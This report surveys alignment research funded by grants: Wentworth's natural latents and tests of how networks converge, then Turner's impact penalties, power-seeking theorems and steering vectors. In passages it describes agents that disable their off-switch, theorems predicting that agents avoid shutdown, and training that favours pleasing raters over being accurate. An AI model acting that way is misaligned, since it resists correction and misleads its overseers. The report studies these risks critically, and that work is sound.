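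Alice has her guarantee if her concept is a natural latent, because Bob's concepts form a mediator and a natural latent is a function of every mediator. Only a natural latent gives her this guarantee. Bob might use the whole of *X* as his latent, since someone who already knows *X* can't learn anything more about *Y* by looking at *X* again. Alice's concept would then have to be a function of *X*. Bob might instead use the whole of *Y*, so her concept would also have to be a function of *Y*, which makes it redundant.

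This partly answers the problem of the coffee robot, which may be pursuing coffee or just a brown patch in its camera's picture. Let *X* be the picture and *Y* the reading of a chemical sensor beside the cup. The information they share is roughly whether the cup contains coffee. It doesn't include the exact shape of the brown patch, because the sensor doesn't register it. But if the robot has only a camera, and *X* and *Y* are the left and right halves of the picture, the patch's colour could be a natural latent. The concept depends on how the world is divided, and the theory assumes that the two minds have already agreed on the division.

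The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions. If Bob is certain that every coin is fair, he sees no dependence between the batches, so he needs no latent, and Alice can't recover the bias from his model. The limit of ε_med + 2ε_red covers small failures of mediation and redundancy, but not small differences between Alice's and Bob's predictions. Real minds always disagree somewhat, so this is a significant gap for anyone who wants to apply the theorem to a person and a neural network.

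Many pairs of observations have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if some quantity can be computed from either observation and the two are independent given that quantity. If every combination of *X* and *Y* is possible, however unlikely, an exact latent exists only when the two are completely independent, and then it is trivial. Even the two batches of 100 flips have only an approximate natural latent, because an 80% coin could come up tails every time.

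Even when all the assumptions hold, the theorem doesn't guarantee that Bob's concept is easy to find. He could encrypt the first batch of flips and decrypt it whenever he needed to make a prediction. The bias would still be a function of what he stored, as the theorem requires, but an engineer without the key would see only noise. Wentworth had raised this possibility with Filan, and expected evolution and training to favour systems with more readable structure, though the theorem doesn't address whether they do.

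The theorem also does not show that Bob will represent the natural latent as a separate concept. Wentworth and Lorell give two informal reasons to expect that he will. A system with limited internal capacity should favour the smallest mediator, and a system with unreliable inputs should keep track of information that several of them reveal. Both reasons are plausible and justify testing real AI models, but they are not a proof.

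The paper suggests that scientists could use the same conditions to choose concepts that will outlast their theories. If a theory correctly predicts two parts of the world, its natural latents must be recoverable from any later theory that makes the same predictions about those parts and explains how they are related. Newton's physics has roughly this relationship to general relativity where gravity is weak and speeds are low. The method can protect a concept when the explanation changes and the predictions hold, but scientists can't know in advance which predictions new evidence will overturn.

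### A proof that failed

Wentworth and Lorell's first definition of redundancy, from 2023, was weaker. It required only that someone who has seen one part learns nothing more about the latent from the other. A reader suggested the example of a bathroom where the temperature affects whether the mirror fogs and whether you get goosebumps. If the mirror and your skin are equally good clues to the temperature, then after looking at one you learn nothing more about it from the other. The temperature is then a natural latent in the weaker sense, which Wentworth and Lorell call stochastic, even though you can't determine it exactly from either clue.

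The weaker definition allows a latent to include noise. The temperature combined with an unrelated coin toss still satisfies it, so two stochastic natural latents need not determine each other. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* (Wentworth, July 2024) introduced the stronger definition, under which each part must nearly determine the latent's value. In the bathroom example, the deterministic latent is roughly whether the temperature is in the range that fogs the mirror.

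Stochastic latents are easier to look for in data, but deterministic ones give better guarantees. Wentworth and Lorell therefore wanted to prove that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one does too, with errors of a similar size. They offered a $500 bounty for a proof in April 2025 and spent most of the next four months working on the problem themselves. In August they announced a proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. They expected most of their later work to build on it.

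The proof relied on a result Wentworth and Lorell had published a day earlier in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (2025). They argued that replacing a latent with a fresh guess at it, based on only one of the parts, could increase the redundancy error at most ninefold. In October, Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood (a 2023 LTFF grantee) showed them that this was wrong.

Wentworth and Lorell first mixed the latent with a constant, so that it only occasionally revealed anything. This made all the errors small. Their mistake was to then use an approximation that they thought was accurate for small errors, when it is accurate only if two probabilities are close in proportion. Mixing can turn probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1 into 0.0002 and 0.0001, but the first is still twice the second.

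By the end of October, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (Lorell, 2025) had proved a similar result with a different measure of error. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each of two distributions with their average, so unlike the Kullback–Leibler divergence, it treats them symmetrically. Under the new measure, each error after the replacement is at most five times the sum of the original errors. Nearly all of the pair's other work used the old measure, and Lorell wasn't sure whether they should switch. The original conjecture remained unproved.

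None of this affected the September 2025 paper, which uses the deterministic definition from the start. In an earlier version, from March 2025, Wentworth and Lorell claimed only that one mind could faithfully express its latent in terms of the other's. With the stronger definition, they could prove that the first mind's latent is a function of the second's. In October, they did lose a reason to think that deterministic latents are about as common as stochastic ones.

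They got it back in August 2026, when Lorell published a proof in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. He had spent about a month experimenting with ways to get AI models to find and formalise it. The total error of a latent is its mediation error plus its two redundancy errors. Lorell proved that for any *X* and *Y* with finitely many values, and any stochastic latent, some deterministic latent has a total error at most 1771 times as large.

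A constant of that size has little practical use. If a stochastic latent has a total error of 0.001 bits, the theorem guarantees a deterministic one with an error of at most 1.771 bits, which is more than the one bit contained in a latent as simple as the coin's bias. Other contributors, also working with AI models, brought the constant down to 698 and then to 96, which would lower the error bound in this example to 0.096 bits. Lorell's numerical experiments suggest the true value is around 2. One contributor showed that it can't be lower than about 1.95, and also extended the theorem to any number of parts.

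Readers also tested a stronger version, in which the deterministic latent must mediate at least as well as the stochastic one and only the redundancy error may grow. An AI model found a counterexample, which uses a random bit and a copy of it that is wrong 10% of the time. A stochastic latent that reveals the first bit on a random 1% of occasions, and nothing otherwise, has a redundancy error of 0.0047 bits. Any deterministic latent that mediates as well has a redundancy error of at least 0.47 bits, a hundred times larger. If the stochastic latent reveals the bit on only 0.1% of occasions, the ratio rises to a thousand, so no fixed constant can bound it.

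This episode shows how AI can speed up theoretical work. Two specialists had failed to repair their proof, and AI models helped one of them complete a proof in a month. But the conjecture had been precisely stated since 2025, and the AI-generated proof didn't make clear why it is true. Lorell called the proof unfit to be written out in prose and wanted a simpler one that people could learn from. A contributor who had used a lot of computing on the problem doubted that it was particularly important to the wider theory.

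### Which results appeared during which grant

| Grant | Length | Results |
|---|---|---|
| $30,000, November 2019 | Not stated | The *Abstraction 2020* posts |
| $35,000, May 2021 | Not stated | Telephone theorem, August 2021 |
| $50,000, December 2021, from a private funder | 6 months | Versions of the theorem without layers, which Wentworth mentioned on AXRP in May 2022 |
| $180,000, September 2022 | 1 year | Natural latents, published in December 2023 |
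| $200,000, January 2024 | 1 year | Deterministic natural latents, July 2024 |
| None in the public reports | – | Paper, March and September 2025; failed proof, August 2025; computer-checked proof, August 2026 |

Matching grants to publications by date gives only weak evidence of what each grant paid for. The 2022 stipend would have ended some months before *Natural Latents: The Math* appeared, but the post describes a year of work, so the grant probably covered most of it. The 2021 grant was for tools to test the hypothesis, though its best-known result was a theorem. The 2024 grant was meant to test natural abstractions through products, but that year's main theoretical advance was a better definition.

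Two of the works in the table credit the fund. *Abstraction 2020* names only the LTFF, while the September 2025 paper credits both the LTFF and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker that distributes mainly Jaan Tallinn's money. The LTFF's itemised reports stop in March 2024, so outsiders can't tell whether it paid Wentworth or Lorell again after the January 2024 grant. The paper came almost six years after Wentworth's first grant, a longer period than the full span of his four reported grants. If the LTFF had stopped funding him after the second grant, it would have had the telephone theorem to show for its money, but not natural latents.

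## Tests and criticism of the natural abstraction hypothesis

Wentworth's 2021 grant was for tools to test the natural abstraction hypothesis. He wanted a program that could take a detailed simulation of a physical system and find the summary information that matters to distant parts of the system. By the end of 2025 he hadn't reported one that worked on realistic systems. Other researchers compared dozens of trained neural networks and found that the capable ones resemble each other in some ways. This tests a looser idea than the one in his theorems.

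### The program that was meant to find abstractions

Wentworth had an experiment in mind for each part of the hypothesis. To test whether the world can be summarised briefly, he would simulate a system and measure how many numbers are needed to capture the information that reaches distant parts of it. He would then check whether people recognised those summaries as their own concepts. To test whether other minds converge on the same summaries, he would train a neural network in a simulated world with known abstractions and look for those abstractions inside the network.

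This work required a practical way to calculate information at a distance. The obvious method, listing the probability of every combination of states, is impractical. For a simulated chair leg with 100 small patches of wood, each in one of ten states, the table would need 10¹⁰⁰ entries, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

He gave himself six months. He already had a prototype for linear systems, in which doubling a disturbance doubles its effect, and he hoped to treat more complicated systems as roughly linear over short ranges. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), he explained that this plan failed because of chaos. In a chaotic system, such as the colliding molecules of a gas, small errors wipe out most information, and a natural abstraction is the information that survives. But a chaotic path makes a long loop before returning close to its starting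 point, and most of the loop lies outside the small region that a linear approximation covers. Calculations inside that region can show how fast nearby paths separate, but not which information the whole loop destroys.

Wentworth went back to what he called "glacially slow theorizing". He found the main idea of the telephone theorem, dropped it because it seemed to apply only to deterministic relationships, and recognised its use two and a half months later. In between, he generalised an older statistical result, the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem. Roughly, his version implies that if a few numbers can summarise all the information a large, loosely connected system contains about some unknown, most of the system follows a distribution from the exponential family, which includes the bell curve. A program could store such a distribution as a short list of features instead of an enormous table.

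In *The Plan*, in December 2021, Wentworth felt very close to having his program. He hoped to have efficient algorithms ready to demonstrate in the first half of 2022, after which engineers would apply them to neural networks. A year later, in *The Plan 2022 Update*, he reported that this basically hadn't happened. He and Jeffery Andrade had both tried and failed to calculate abstractions in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. A calculation on a network that generates images had worked "quite well", but he later explained that this was a small network for handwritten digits and that he had counted changing anything in the picture in any natural way as success, which was a low standard.

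His next step was to program a formula for abstractions that used the exponential family. He thought he had just proved it. By March 2023 he had concluded that the proof was wrong, and he thought there was an 80% chance that the claim itself was false.

Wentworth's largest LTFF grant, in January 2024, was for testing natural abstractions through products. Starting in late 2023, he and Lorell spent three to four months on an image editor. It was meant to change natural latents inside an image generator, so that a user could, for example, move one person's head without changing anything else. They tried the quickest and crudest method at every step, expecting to learn something even if it failed. The editor didn't work very well, and Wentworth called the project a pretty major mistake because they had learned so little from it. They also spent several weeks applying the theory to fluids, without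 notable results. A fluid simulator would have been an unusually clear test, since anyone could have compared its speed and accuracy with those of existing simulators.

These failures are only weak evidence against the hypothesis. The editor may have failed because the theory was wrong, because the network stored its concepts in an awkward form, or because the method was crude. A quick test that can't distinguish between these explanations also doesn't help much with improving the theory.

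### What the critics found missing

In March 2023, Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan published a long review of Wentworth's work, after meeting him to check that they had understood it. They wrote full proofs of the telephone theorem and the generalised Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem, which he had only sketched. Wentworth had expected others to do this tidying up, but nobody had for about a year and a half.

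The reviewers broke the hypothesis into nine smaller claims and found that the theorems directly supported few of them. For example, Wentworth had written that it was basically proven that information relevant far away fits into a small summary, but the telephone theorem doesn't limit the size of the summary. A game of telephone in which the players pass on a complete encyclopedia also satisfies the theorem. Wentworth agreed that he had been "a bit overexcited" when he described the claim as basically proven.

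They also objected that his definitions depend on how one divides the world into parts. Suppose two particles lie on a line. Their midpoint is at −5 or 5, and the second particle is 2 units to the right or left of the first, with all four combinations equally likely. The first particle is at −6, −4, 4 or 6, and its position determines the second's. If the two positions are the parts, the system's complete state is a natural latent. But a physicist could equally well describe the system by its midpoint and separation, which are independent and so leave nothing for a natural latent to capture.

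Wentworth replied that the local structure of the universe strongly favours one way of dividing it into variables, because it makes no sense to use variables that mix distant patches of space. Jenner was sceptical, since physicists often describe a large group of particles by its centre of mass and the distances from it. Locality gives a reason to prefer the two positions in the example, but it is less helpful for a text or the inside of a neural network, where distance has no such obvious meaning.

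Another criticism was that Wentworth's early theorems described what happens at infinite distance, while most useful concepts apply at moderate distances. A gear's speed, for example, matters a few feet away but not in another galaxy. Wentworth accepted this, and the natural latents framework that he and Lorell published that December addresses it with explicit error bounds for finite systems. He also accepted that his theorems ignored how a mind encodes its abstractions, and so treated a concept and an encrypted copy of it as equivalent. He said at the time that this problem was his main focus, but it was still on his list of open problems in 2025.

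The lack of experiments worried the reviewers because Wentworth himself considered the hypothesis mostly empirical. In April, September and December 2021, he had seemed optimistic about running tests soon. He answered that he ran experiments when they would help him find the right theory, and wasn't trying to produce an impressive proof for other people. He was also still unsure about the details that would determine what an experiment measured. His approach is sensible for a researcher deciding what to do next, but it's less helpful to a funder, who has to judge renewals on evidence that other people can check.

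Their disagreement about usefulness was harder to resolve. Wentworth thought alignment researchers needed a theory of abstraction before they could define things like values and agents. The reviewers found this plausible but noted that people did much useful probability theory without measure theory, its modern foundation. He replied that people probably had to try and repeatedly fail to solve problems in agent foundations themselves before they saw the need for such a theory. This may be true, but it gives outsiders no way to tell whether the theory is needed or only seems so to people who share his approach.

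Wentworth had a better answer on interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. The reviewers thought that if researchers understand a network's inputs and can follow its calculations, they can work out what its internal parts represent. Wentworth pointed out that researchers already have every calculation a network performs, so if that were enough, the problem would already be solved. Jenner agreed that the existing successes were mostly in small, simple cases. He later stood by the criticisms but regretted not making it clearer that he was far less optimistic than Wentworth. He also had the impression that people discussed natural abstractions much less than in 2023.

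### Whether separately trained networks agree

The reviewers thought researchers who examined real networks were already making progress on whether different minds learn the same abstractions. The evidence in 2023 was mixed. For example, Chan and two colleagues had trained networks of the same design on the same data in the same order and found that they learned different ways to do simple algebra.

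A year later, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that capable networks are converging. A network represents each picture as a long list of numbers, and comparing these lists shows which pictures it places closest together. For a photograph of a lighthouse, for example, one can find the ten nearest pictures according to each of two networks. If three pictures are in both sets, the overlap is 30%. The average overlap across many pictures measures how similarly the two networks organise them.

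Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models on photographs of places. The models differed in design, training data and objective, and those that solved more of a set of standard visual tasks resembled each other more. The researchers then compared vision models with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. They checked whether a language model placed two captions close together when a vision model placed the matching pictures close together. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear.

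This was striking because many of the vision models had not been trained on any text. CLIP models, which learn from pictures and text together, matched language models more closely, but the match weakened after further training to classify images. Huh and colleagues suggested that networks are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". They argued that fewer representations work as a network has to do more tasks, and that larger networks are more likely to find one that works. They also recognised that networks with different senses may never converge completely, because touch, for example, can convey shapes but not colours.

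In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger, Wen and Brbić showed that larger networks can look more similar merely because they are larger. One common measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares all the similarities between pictures at once. In an idealised case where two unrelated networks each describe 1,000 pictures with 1,000 random numbers per picture, CKA would be about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, although it should be near zero. With 4,000 numbers per picture, it would be about 0.8. Neighbour overlap largely avoids this problem because the overlap expected by chance doesn't depend on the size of the networks. For lists of ten neighbours among 1,000 pictures, it is always 1%.

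Depth also inflates similarity scores, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. Suppose each pair of layers has an independent 1% chance of looking similar by luck. Two four-layer networks have 16 pairs and a 15% chance of at least one lucky match, while two twelve-layer networks have 144 pairs and a 76% chance. Real layer pairs aren't independent, so the effect is smaller, but it still favours deeper networks.

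To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairs of items, so that the lighthouse in one network might be matched with a frog in the other. They recalculated the score many times and counted only similarity above what shuffled data typically produced. When a study reported the best match over all layers, they also took the best match over all layers of the shuffled data. After this correction, similarity mostly stopped growing with network size for measures like CKA, while neighbour overlap between vision and language models remained significant. The main evidence from 2024 used neighbour overlap, so much of it still held, but it showed only that the networks agreed on which items were close, not on how close they were.

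Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) questioned the correction in *From Plato to Aristotle*, showing that Gröger and colleagues' calibration of the best match over layers could itself remove the trend in CKA. It is therefore still unclear whether networks converge in their overall structure. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so contrasting "local" with "global" agreement may be misleading. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports that a model's performance is linked to its similarity to other models only when similarity is measured by neighbour overlap, and that researchers have not agreed on what the models are converging to.

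Some of the dispute is philosophical. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that separately trained models have similar structure but rejects the Platonic explanation, because the world's events aren't a representation and so can't be what representations converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the more practical worry that some of the agreement may reflect spurious correlations. Shuffling can rule out agreement by chance, but it can't rule out the possibility that two networks that seem to recognise lighthouses are both responding to the surrounding sky.

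### From similar networks to safe ones

These experiments don't directly test Wentworth's theory. His theorem about natural latents doesn't restrict distances inside a network. A network could stretch some of its internal dimensions and shrink others, which would change the distances but keep all the information, so the failure of distances to match is little evidence against his hypothesis. Agreement about neighbours is only modest evidence for it, since two networks might both place lighthouses together because they are tall and pale, even if neither has a concept that includes lighthouses and excludes windmills. A direct test would calculate a natural latent for some scene and check whether it can be read from networks of very different designs, but that would require something like the tool Wentworth couldn't build.

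The training data also make it hard to say whether alien minds would have human concepts. People chose what to photograph and wrote the captions, so two networks may agree because the world has a natural structure or because both learned from human choices about what is worth recording. Wentworth preferred to study image generators partly because text is already a high-level human description. Networks trained only on sonar recordings or the motion of fluids would be a harder test.

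Comparing models with brains is a closer test of whether models learn human concepts. Huh and colleagues pointed to earlier studies in which artificial networks resembled brain activity and matched people's judgements of which images look alike. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) predicts from this that if scale and better performance push models towards a representation that brains share, they should also make models more similar to brains. That result would support the idea that people and machines organise what they perceive in similar ways, but it wouldn't show that they share concepts such as fairness or consent, which matter more for alignment and are much harder to show in images.

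Even an AI with all the right concepts could pursue the wrong one. In *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023), Wentworth expected the natural abstraction part of "alignment by default" to work, but repeated an earlier estimate that rewarding such a network for good behaviour had only about a 10% chance of success. His objection was that human raters make predictable mistakes. For example, they might reward a summary that contains a confident error because it seems accurate. If the network has separate concepts for "accurate" and "seems accurate to the rater", the second fits the rewards better, so training would favour it. Both concepts could be natural, so convergence on natural concepts doesn't solve this problem.

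Wentworth planned to find a suitable concept inside an AI and make it the target of whatever part of the AI searches for plans. Readers of *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) argued about whether this is possible. One thought that concepts like love and humour depend on the architecture of the human mind, and might not be natural for an AI. Another doubted that a mind keeps its goals in one replaceable place. He imagined editing a person to spend fifty years on an island working on a single problem in number theory. The person would eventually ask why, and an edit that prevented the question might also damage the curiosity needed to solve the problem.

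A third reader replied that people can plan for goals they don't have almost as well as for their own. This suggests that the ability to plan is at least partly separate from the goal, and that someone who understood the mechanism might be able to redirect it. But planning for such a goal for ten minutes is very different from keeping it for years, and the proposal depends on an AI keeping its new goal as it becomes more capable.

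### Wentworth's own schedule

Wentworth has published a progress report around the end of every year since 2021, so readers can compare his forecasts with what happened. In the first, he gave his plan a better than even chance of working before AI could kill everyone, and expected AI that capable in perhaps 10–15 years. He thought the date would matter little to his choice of research until it was 18–24 months away, about the time he would need to build something from whatever theory he had. A year later he said he had privately estimated that the whole plan would take eight years, about three for the core theory and five for making it work in practice.

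| Forecast | Made | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for finding abstractions ready to demonstrate in the first half of 2022 | December 2021 | Missed |
| Alignment research has agreed questions and tools within about five years | December 2021 | He had largely given up hope of this happening soon by the end of 2024 |
| Core theory takes about three years from the end of 2021 | 2022 | He was still looking for the next major step at the end of 2025 |

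In 2022 he still considered the eight-year estimate on track. Theory had progressed faster than he expected and practice slightly slower, which he acknowledged could be a sign that the theory was becoming detached from reality. He also saw other researchers converging on the problem of abstraction. He gave a 40% chance that within one to two years the field would mainly be working on decoding the internal language of neural networks.

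By the end of 2024 he put the chance of a good outcome below 50%, largely because he no longer expected the field to converge soon. He and Lorell thought they would have to work three to four times as fast to be roughly on track. He estimated that working with Lorell had already tripled his productivity, so he thought another such increase was plausible. His timelines were two to three years if the new reasoning models could soon improve themselves, and about ten years otherwise.

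The 2025 update describes natural latents as a major foothold and the search for the next one as "wide open". One approach to that search is to study physical systems and learn which summaries suit them. Natural latents might identify temperature and pressure as the right quantities for describing a gas, but they don't supply the law that relates the two. The other approach is to train various networks on real-world data and look for general rules about how patterns in the data end up in the networks. Wentworth and Lorell understand this second approach less well, but it is closer to the experiments on convergence and could produce the tests that critics asked for in 2023.

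One reader complained that Wentworth was jumping from a few examples to a general theory, and confusing particular objects, like one tree, with categories, like trees in general. Another guessed that 10,000 people in history had added at least as much to the understanding of concepts, but also thought Wentworth was very likely among the ten people who understood alignment best. Both opinions can be true, because alignment is a small field and Wentworth could stand out in it while still being far from solving the ancient problem of how concepts work.

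Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, estimates that one to ten full-time researchers work on the topic. It also lists related theories by people other than Wentworth, including one that Lang, his former critic, developed with LTFF grantee Matthias Georg Mayer and others. The September 2025 paper credits the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has probably paid for some of Wentworth's work since his last recorded LTFF grant.

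Wentworth's original eight-year timeline ends in late 2029. If he had finished the core theory on the day he published his 2025 update, five more years of practical work would have taken him to the end of 2030. A one-year delay would be unremarkable for research this ambitious, but he was still looking for the next piece of the theory and gave no date for finding it.

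## Alex Turner's path from impact measures to steering vectors

Unlike Wentworth, who worked on one question throughout his LTFF grants, Alex Turner changed direction at least twice. The fund approved money for him every year from 2019 to 2023, first for work on limiting an AI's side effects, then for theorems about power, and eventually for experiments on language models that had little to do with his original proposal. His case is some evidence of what a funder gets by supporting a researcher through such changes, though universities and other funders also supported him.

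### Charging an agent for its side effects

An engineer who rewards a factory robot for assembling widgets may forget to penalise it for spilling paint or breaking the conveyor belt, and nobody can list everything the robot should leave alone. In the summer of 2018, as a doctoral student at Oregon State University, Turner devised a method that does not need such a list. Spilled paint gets in the way of many different goals, so he proposed penalising an agent whenever it changed its ability to pursue other goals, even ones chosen at random.

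He called this attainable utility preservation (AUP). Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, start with the agent's ordinary reward *R* and add a set of auxiliary goals. Let *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) be the total reward the agent could expect under auxiliary goal *i* if it took action *a* in situation *s* and then pursued that goal as well as possible. Let ∅ stand for doing nothing. The agent then maximises

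*R*_AUP(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) − λ · Σᵢ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)| / Σᵢ *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅).

λ sets how cautious the agent is. Dividing by the last sum turns the penalty into a fraction of everything the agent could achieve, so it doesn't matter whether the auxiliary goals' rewards are in ones or in thousands.

Suppose a robot can carry a box straight through a vase or around it, and treat each route as a single action. The direct route earns 1 and the detour 0.9. There are two auxiliary goals, and the robot could still earn 10 on each if it did nothing. The detour lowers one of these figures to 9.9, while breaking the vase lowers it to 4. With λ at 0.67, the default in the experiments, the direct route scores 1 − 0.67 × 6/20 = 0.80 and the detour scores 0.9 − 0.67 × 0.1/20, or just under 0.90, so the robot takes the detour.

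AUP penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. If somebody is about to switch the agent off, doing nothing will soon leave it unable to achieve anything. Disabling the switch would leave it far more able than doing nothing would, so AUP penalizes that heavily. An earlier method that penalized only losses let the agent disable the switch.

Turner and his co-authors tested AUP in five small grid worlds. In one, the agent could push a crate into a corner from which nobody could retrieve it. Full AUP behaved well in all five worlds, which none of the six alternatives did. In the crate world, five random auxiliary goals were enough for it to behave well. But full AUP planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of its world. A simpler version, which learned by trial and error, disabled the off-switch because it looked only one step ahead. For an agent whose auxiliary goal was to stay on, disabling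 the switch immediately was worth 250, and waiting one step first was worth 249. The penalty was therefore 1, when it should have been about 250.

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) moved to SafeLife, a video game with billions of possible states. In the game, living cells spread and die by simple rules. They rewarded the agent for building or removing certain patterns and measured the damage it did to green ones without showing it the results. The only auxiliary goal came from a network that had learned to compress the screen into a single number, and this goal contained no information about which cells mattered.

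| Task | Reward compared with an ordinary agent | Side effects compared with an ordinary agent |
|---|---|---|
| Building patterns, easy levels | Higher | 28% |
| Removing patterns | About equal | About 75% |
| Building patterns among more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Building patterns while new cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |

The last row is the most impressive, because one might expect a cautious agent to get less done. In the other three tasks, agents trained with a cruder penalty for changing any cell prevented damage about as well as AUP, or better, but earned less reward. In the fourth, they usually earned nothing. The agents were tested in the levels they had trained on, so these figures don't show how AUP would perform in unfamiliar ones, although separate runs in constantly changing levels were encouraging. The researchers couldn't explain why four or eight auxiliary goals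 worked worse than one, when adding goals had helped in the grid worlds.

λ still had to be chosen by trial and error, and an agent with too high a value stopped moving. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), published seven years after the first AUP paper, lists this among the method's main limitations, along with the lack of any guarantee about how often the agent will do damage. Its own method adjusts λ while the system runs, which gives a guarantee on the long-run rate of bad outcomes.

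### One outcome on the left, three on the right

AUP needs a measure of how well an agent could pursue many different goals, and an average of that measure is a natural definition of power. This definition led Turner to ask whether intelligent agents would usually want power. Some researchers had long argued that they would, because money, resources and staying switched on help with almost any goal. Others thought this argument projected human ambition onto machines. In a 2021 AXRP interview with Turner, Daniel Filan introduced both lines of research as studies of the range of goals an agent can achieve.

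A small decision tree can illustrate the main idea of *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019). An agent must choose between two branches. The left branch leads to one final outcome, and the right branch leads to a room from which the agent can choose any of three. The final outcome lasts forever, and the agent cares only about its long-run average reward, so rewards along the way don't matter.

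Suppose the rewards for the four outcomes are independent and identically distributed, which means that the same random process sets each one separately. If ties are impossible, each outcome has the same chance of being the best. Three of the four are on the right, so an agent that always gets the best outcome will go right three times in four. If the outcome on the left is being switched off, the agent will usually avoid it. With a thousand outcomes on the right, it would avoid being switched off 99.9% of the time.

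The theorem doesn't depend on rewards being random. Take any four different numbers, such as 1, 2, 3 and 10, and assign them to the outcomes in all 24 possible ways. The 10 falls on the left in 6 of these and on the right in 18. In general, suppose that swapping the labels of some states turns one set of long-run outcomes into part of a larger set, and that neither set overlaps with the remaining outcomes. Then for any reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements favour the larger set as favour the smaller.

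Turner and his co-authors define the power of a state as

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)],

where *V*\*(*s*) is the most reward an agent starting in *s* can collect, γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and E is the average over possible reward functions. The definition subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent has no control over where it starts. If each reward in the tree is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the left outcome has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one reward. The room on the right has a POWER of 3/4, the average of the largest of three.

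An action that leads to more power isn't always more likely to be the best one. The paper's appendix describes an environment in which one move gives access to three outcomes and another gives access to only two of them. The first move leads to more POWER (3/4 against 2/3), but it is the best move for only a third of goals because it is a longer route for the rest.

### Why trained models are a different matter

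The theorem assumes a finite world that the agent can observe completely, and a policy that gets the highest possible reward in it. Real neural networks come close to this only in toy problems. The result also depends on symmetries that irregular randomness in the environment can break. If the agent could return from the left-hand outcome to the fork, going left would not reduce its long-run reward, so the argument would no longer predict its first move.

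Another problem is that "most" counts every rearrangement of the rewards equally, but engineers don't choose rewards at random. A company that wants its robot to accept being switched off can put the 10 on the left. Turner and his co-authors acknowledged this, but replied that it may be hard to find a reward function that doesn't encourage bad behaviour. They may be right, but the theorem doesn't prove this claim about engineering.

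The count also depends on how the outcomes are described. Suppose being switched off could leave the robot parked in any of ten places, each with its own reward. The left then has ten outcomes and the right has three, so the same reasoning predicts that the robot will choose to be switched off ten times in thirteen. Someone has to decide whether to count those ten outcomes as one, because the mathematics doesn't determine the answer.

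The paper says that its results "do not mathematically prove that hypothetical superintelligent AI agents will seek power". But it is somewhat understandable that some readers came away with a stronger impression, because the title omits most of the assumptions and the discussion suggests that agents of this kind would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad argued that this and similar theorems don't support the case for AI as an existential threat.

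*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) removes the assumption of perfect behaviour. An agent that always picks the second-best of the four outcomes also goes right three times in four, and so does one that always picks the worst. The argument only requires the decision-maker to be retargetable, which roughly means that when the rewards are swapped between outcomes, its choice changes to match. This makes the result much more general, but it also makes the word "seek" harder to defend, since an agent that reliably picks the worst outcome isn't pursuing power in any ordinary sense.

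Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), predicts that trained systems will tend to seek power "insofar as learned policies optimize the reward function they were trained on". He soon came to doubt that learned policies do this. Someone had told him that thinking about optimal policies at all was misguided. In a later reply to that person, Turner agreed and called his failure to listen a serious error that had made his work much less impactful. He still thought the theorems revealed something interesting about systems that plan using internally represented goals. Habryka wrote in the 2023 report by Bergal and colleagues that Turner seemed to share Habryka's regret about the theorems' academic presentation.

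### What rewards leave behind

Turner helped formulate shard theory in 2022, at first as a theory of human values. On this view, a reward strengthens whatever internal process led to the rewarded action, mainly in situations like the one where the action happened. A robot rewarded for delivering coffee might end up with a pull towards cups in the kitchen and another towards clear paths in the corridor. Each pull, or shard, influences the robot's decisions only in some situations, and none of them has to be a desire for reward.

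If this is right, the policy that earns the most reward is a poor guide to what a trained network will do, and a researcher has to look inside the network to find out. Shard theory is much less precise than the power-seeking theorem, so it was harder to prove anything with it, but it suggested experiments. Turner mentored a team at MATS that studied a network trained to solve mazes and learned to control its behaviour by changing its internal activity. They then tried something similar on language models.

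### Adding love and subtracting hate

As a language model processes text, it represents each word or piece of a word as a long list of numbers, called activations, which each layer of the network updates. GPT-2-XL, the 2019 model on which the team did its early experiments, uses lists of 1,600 numbers. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, run the model once on the prompt "Love" and once on "Hate", record the activations at a chosen layer, and subtract the second list from the first. The difference is a steering vector. When the model later reads a user's prompt, they add a multiple of the vector at the same layer:

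*h*_new = *h* + *c* · (*h*_love − *h*_hate).

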